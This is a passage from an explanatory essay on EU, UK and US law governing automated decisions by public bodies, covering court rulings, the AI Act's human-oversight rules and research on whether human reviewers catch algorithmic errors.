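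It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to public bodies. Officers in Croydon issued visas to nearly half the visitors whom the streaming tool rated red, so a red rating would not have met the "almost all cases" standard. Many public bodies also calculate the scores they use. The CJEU was worried about a gap in the law in cases with three parties, where one company creates the score and another uses it. A benefits office that does both can explain the score, so that part of the reasoning doesn't apply to it, although the broad meaning of "decision" still does. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a wide view on the day of the ruling, saying that organizations often use AI systems for similar preparatory work.

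Case selection is harder to fit into Article 22 than a refused loan. A model that picks benefit claims for checking may fully determine who gets checked, but for Article 22 to apply, the check must also affect the claimant significantly. A phone call to confirm an address probably doesn't. A check that holds up a family's money, as one triggered by the Dutch childcare benefit model could, is much more likely to qualify, but SCHUFA does not settle whether it does.

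### What an explanation has to contain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the case, which came from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

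The court held that she had a right to know how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be short and clear enough for her to challenge the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets that requirement. The CJEU suggested that telling someone how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different could be enough.

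For example, a benefits office could tell a claimant: "The model selected your claim mainly because you have moved three times in a year. With one move, it would not have selected you." A claimant who moved only once would know what to dispute. The explanation would help less if the claimant did move three times but thinks moving shouldn't count. To argue that, the claimant would need to know whether people who move often make more errors.

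A company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it must then show the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when access would reveal a trade secret. About two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the right to information on credit scores.

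This right applies to automated decisions under Article 22. An agency that can show its staff really decide each case may therefore owe people less information about the score, even if the score determined which people's cases staff looked at.

### Flagged air passengers

The EU has much more specific rules for air passengers. Under its directive on passenger name records, airlines send booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with preset criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the European Commission describes these criteria as search profiles, based on past and current investigations, for finding suspects the police don't yet know about.

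A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of the crimes the directive covers. They must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and can't put people at a particular disadvantage because of their ethnicity or religion, even indirectly. The units must also review the criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false matches.

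The court also held that "preset" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also objected to such systems because people might be unable to find out why one had flagged a passenger. In that case, neither staff reviewing the match nor a passenger challenging it in court could do so properly.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that learns from past data once and then stays fixed. Such a model doesn't change its own criteria, so it seems to fall outside the ban's wording. But a fixed random forest with hundreds of trees can be just as hard to understand as one that keeps updating, so the court's second reason applies to both. Verfassungsblog (2023) calls the passage ambiguous and suggests that units may use machine learning to set criteria only under very strict conditions. For example, a unit could use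 a model to look for patterns and have analysts turn the useful ones into written rules.

Staff have to review every match individually before passing it on to the police or another authority. They may pass it on only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion and no reason to think that the match is discriminatory. The unit needs clear criteria for this review and must keep records of it. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority must prefer the reviewer's result. A passenger who goes to court must generally be able to see the evidence, including the criteria, except where state security is at stake.

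The review is essential because most matches are wrong. In 2018 and 2019, staff cleared at least five out of every six people the software flagged, so they plainly didn't approve whatever it gave them. But the figure combines database matches with matches to the preset criteria. It may be fairly easy to see that a passenger merely has the same name as a wanted person, while judging whether someone's travel pattern is suspicious is harder. The figure also doesn't show how many of the rejected matches were correct, or how many dangerous passengers the software never flagged.

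This judgment shows how much detail a court can demand when it relies on human review to make a system lawful. It interprets a directive on air travel, so it doesn't ban self-learning models in welfare or tax offices.

### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes:

- judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits, or reducing or reclaiming those benefits
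- assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing the risks posed by travelers, and helping officials examine visa and asylum applications
- some uses in policing and the courts

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include restaurant inspections. Its preamble says that tools made for tax authorities' administrative work should not count as policing tools, so software that chooses ordinary tax audits will usually not be high-risk. It is less clear whether the entry on benefits covers a model that only chooses which claims to check.

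A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor or preparatory work. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The builder of a risk score for benefit claimants therefore can't avoid the rules by calling the score preparatory.

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system has to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14 also specifically requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. The office using the system has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but the Act doesn't specify what share of the system's mistakes overseers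 should catch, and people trained to recognize automation bias can still have it.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above and August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices.

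In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would say when organizations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal is in a separate bill, so the AI amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not change Article 22. If the EU adopts it, the change may matter more to banks than to public bodies, which would still generally need a law authorizing their automated decisions. Courts would still have to decide when a score counts as the decision.

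### The British and American tests

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. The Information Commissioner's Office had already said in its guidance that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't count.

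The Act also makes automated decisions easier to justify. An organization can generally make them if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and challenge the decision, and provides human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity.

The British test depends on what the person did, while the SCHUFA test depends on how much the score mattered. Suppose an officer spends twenty minutes reading each file in full and follows the score in 98 cases out of 100. The officer was probably meaningfully involved under the British test, but a court applying SCHUFA could still find that the score played a determining role. An officer who ignores the score and rejects applications at random would probably fail the British test, even though the score determined nothing.

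The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies instead follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes an AI system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or significant effects on people, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The five IRS tools that the inspector general reviewed in 2026 were in this class. Agencies have to test high-impact systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should also have a way to appeal.

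"Principal basis" is about as vague as "draws strongly", but an American agency can't escape these duties just by adding a reviewer, as an organization might try to do under Article 22. The memorandum's weakness is enforcement. It is a White House instruction to federal agencies, so it doesn't bind states or counties, and someone harmed by a tool can't use it as OQ used the GDPR.

### Can people do what the rules require?

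*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions or give people rights when they are subject to one. Another fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green is skeptical of all these rules.

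He argues that restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to avoid, since under their wording, adding even a token reviewer may be enough. In most of the controversial public systems, a person already makes the final decision, so these laws don't apply. A year later, the SCHUFA ruling closed part of this loophole in the EU.

His more serious objection is that even a conscientious reviewer usually can't do the job. People tend to follow bad advice and reject good advice because they are poor at telling the two apart. In one study he cites, London police officers thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they really were. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode recommendations to release people, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also doubts that "meaningful" rules help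 much, because officials in many high-stakes systems can already override the software and tend to do so badly.

He adds that a human reviewer can make matters worse by giving everyone a false sense of security. An agency can justify buying a faulty tool by promising that staff will catch its mistakes. When they don't, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result. SCHUFA made a similar defense, but pointed to its customers instead of front-line staff.

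Defenders of human review usually argue that it fails when organizations set it up badly. According to earlier research quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, people often rubber-stamp decisions because they lack "the time, context or skills" to make a proper one. If so, the remedy is to give reviewers more time, better information and real authority to disagree.

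The authority to overrule an algorithm clearly isn't enough. Boston's restaurant inspectors were free to ignore the algorithms' picks, but their own picks were mostly worse. Time alone may not help much either. Child welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, had time to discuss each report, but a score hardly ever changed their decision.

The case for better information is stronger. Screeners in Allegheny County could check scores against the records, and they caught many that were mistakenly low, though few that were mistakenly high. Green mentions their success as an exception. In the randomized trial in Colorado, teams knew about the current allegation, which the model did not use, and they made better choices when they could also see the score. Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms, made before that trial, now looks too broad. People seem to do better when they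 know something relevant that the model doesn't and can check what it got wrong, and to add little when they see only a score and the data behind it.

Green would still let governments use algorithms and human review, but an agency would have to justify each tool in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. This would delay useful tools as well as harmful ones, and a small county may not have the staff to run a proper study. But the demand for evidence is reasonable, because an agency that relies on reviewers to catch errors should know how many they catch.

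An agency could test fairly cheaply whether its reviewers catch wrong scores. It could take 200 old cases with correct low scores, change the scores in a randomly chosen half to high ones, and have staff who haven't seen the cases decide them as usual, with no effect on the people concerned. If staff would stop payment in 20 of the 100 cases with low scores but in 75 of the 100 with altered scores, the agency would know that its reviewers were not catching the errors, and a court would have good evidence that the score determined most of the decisions.
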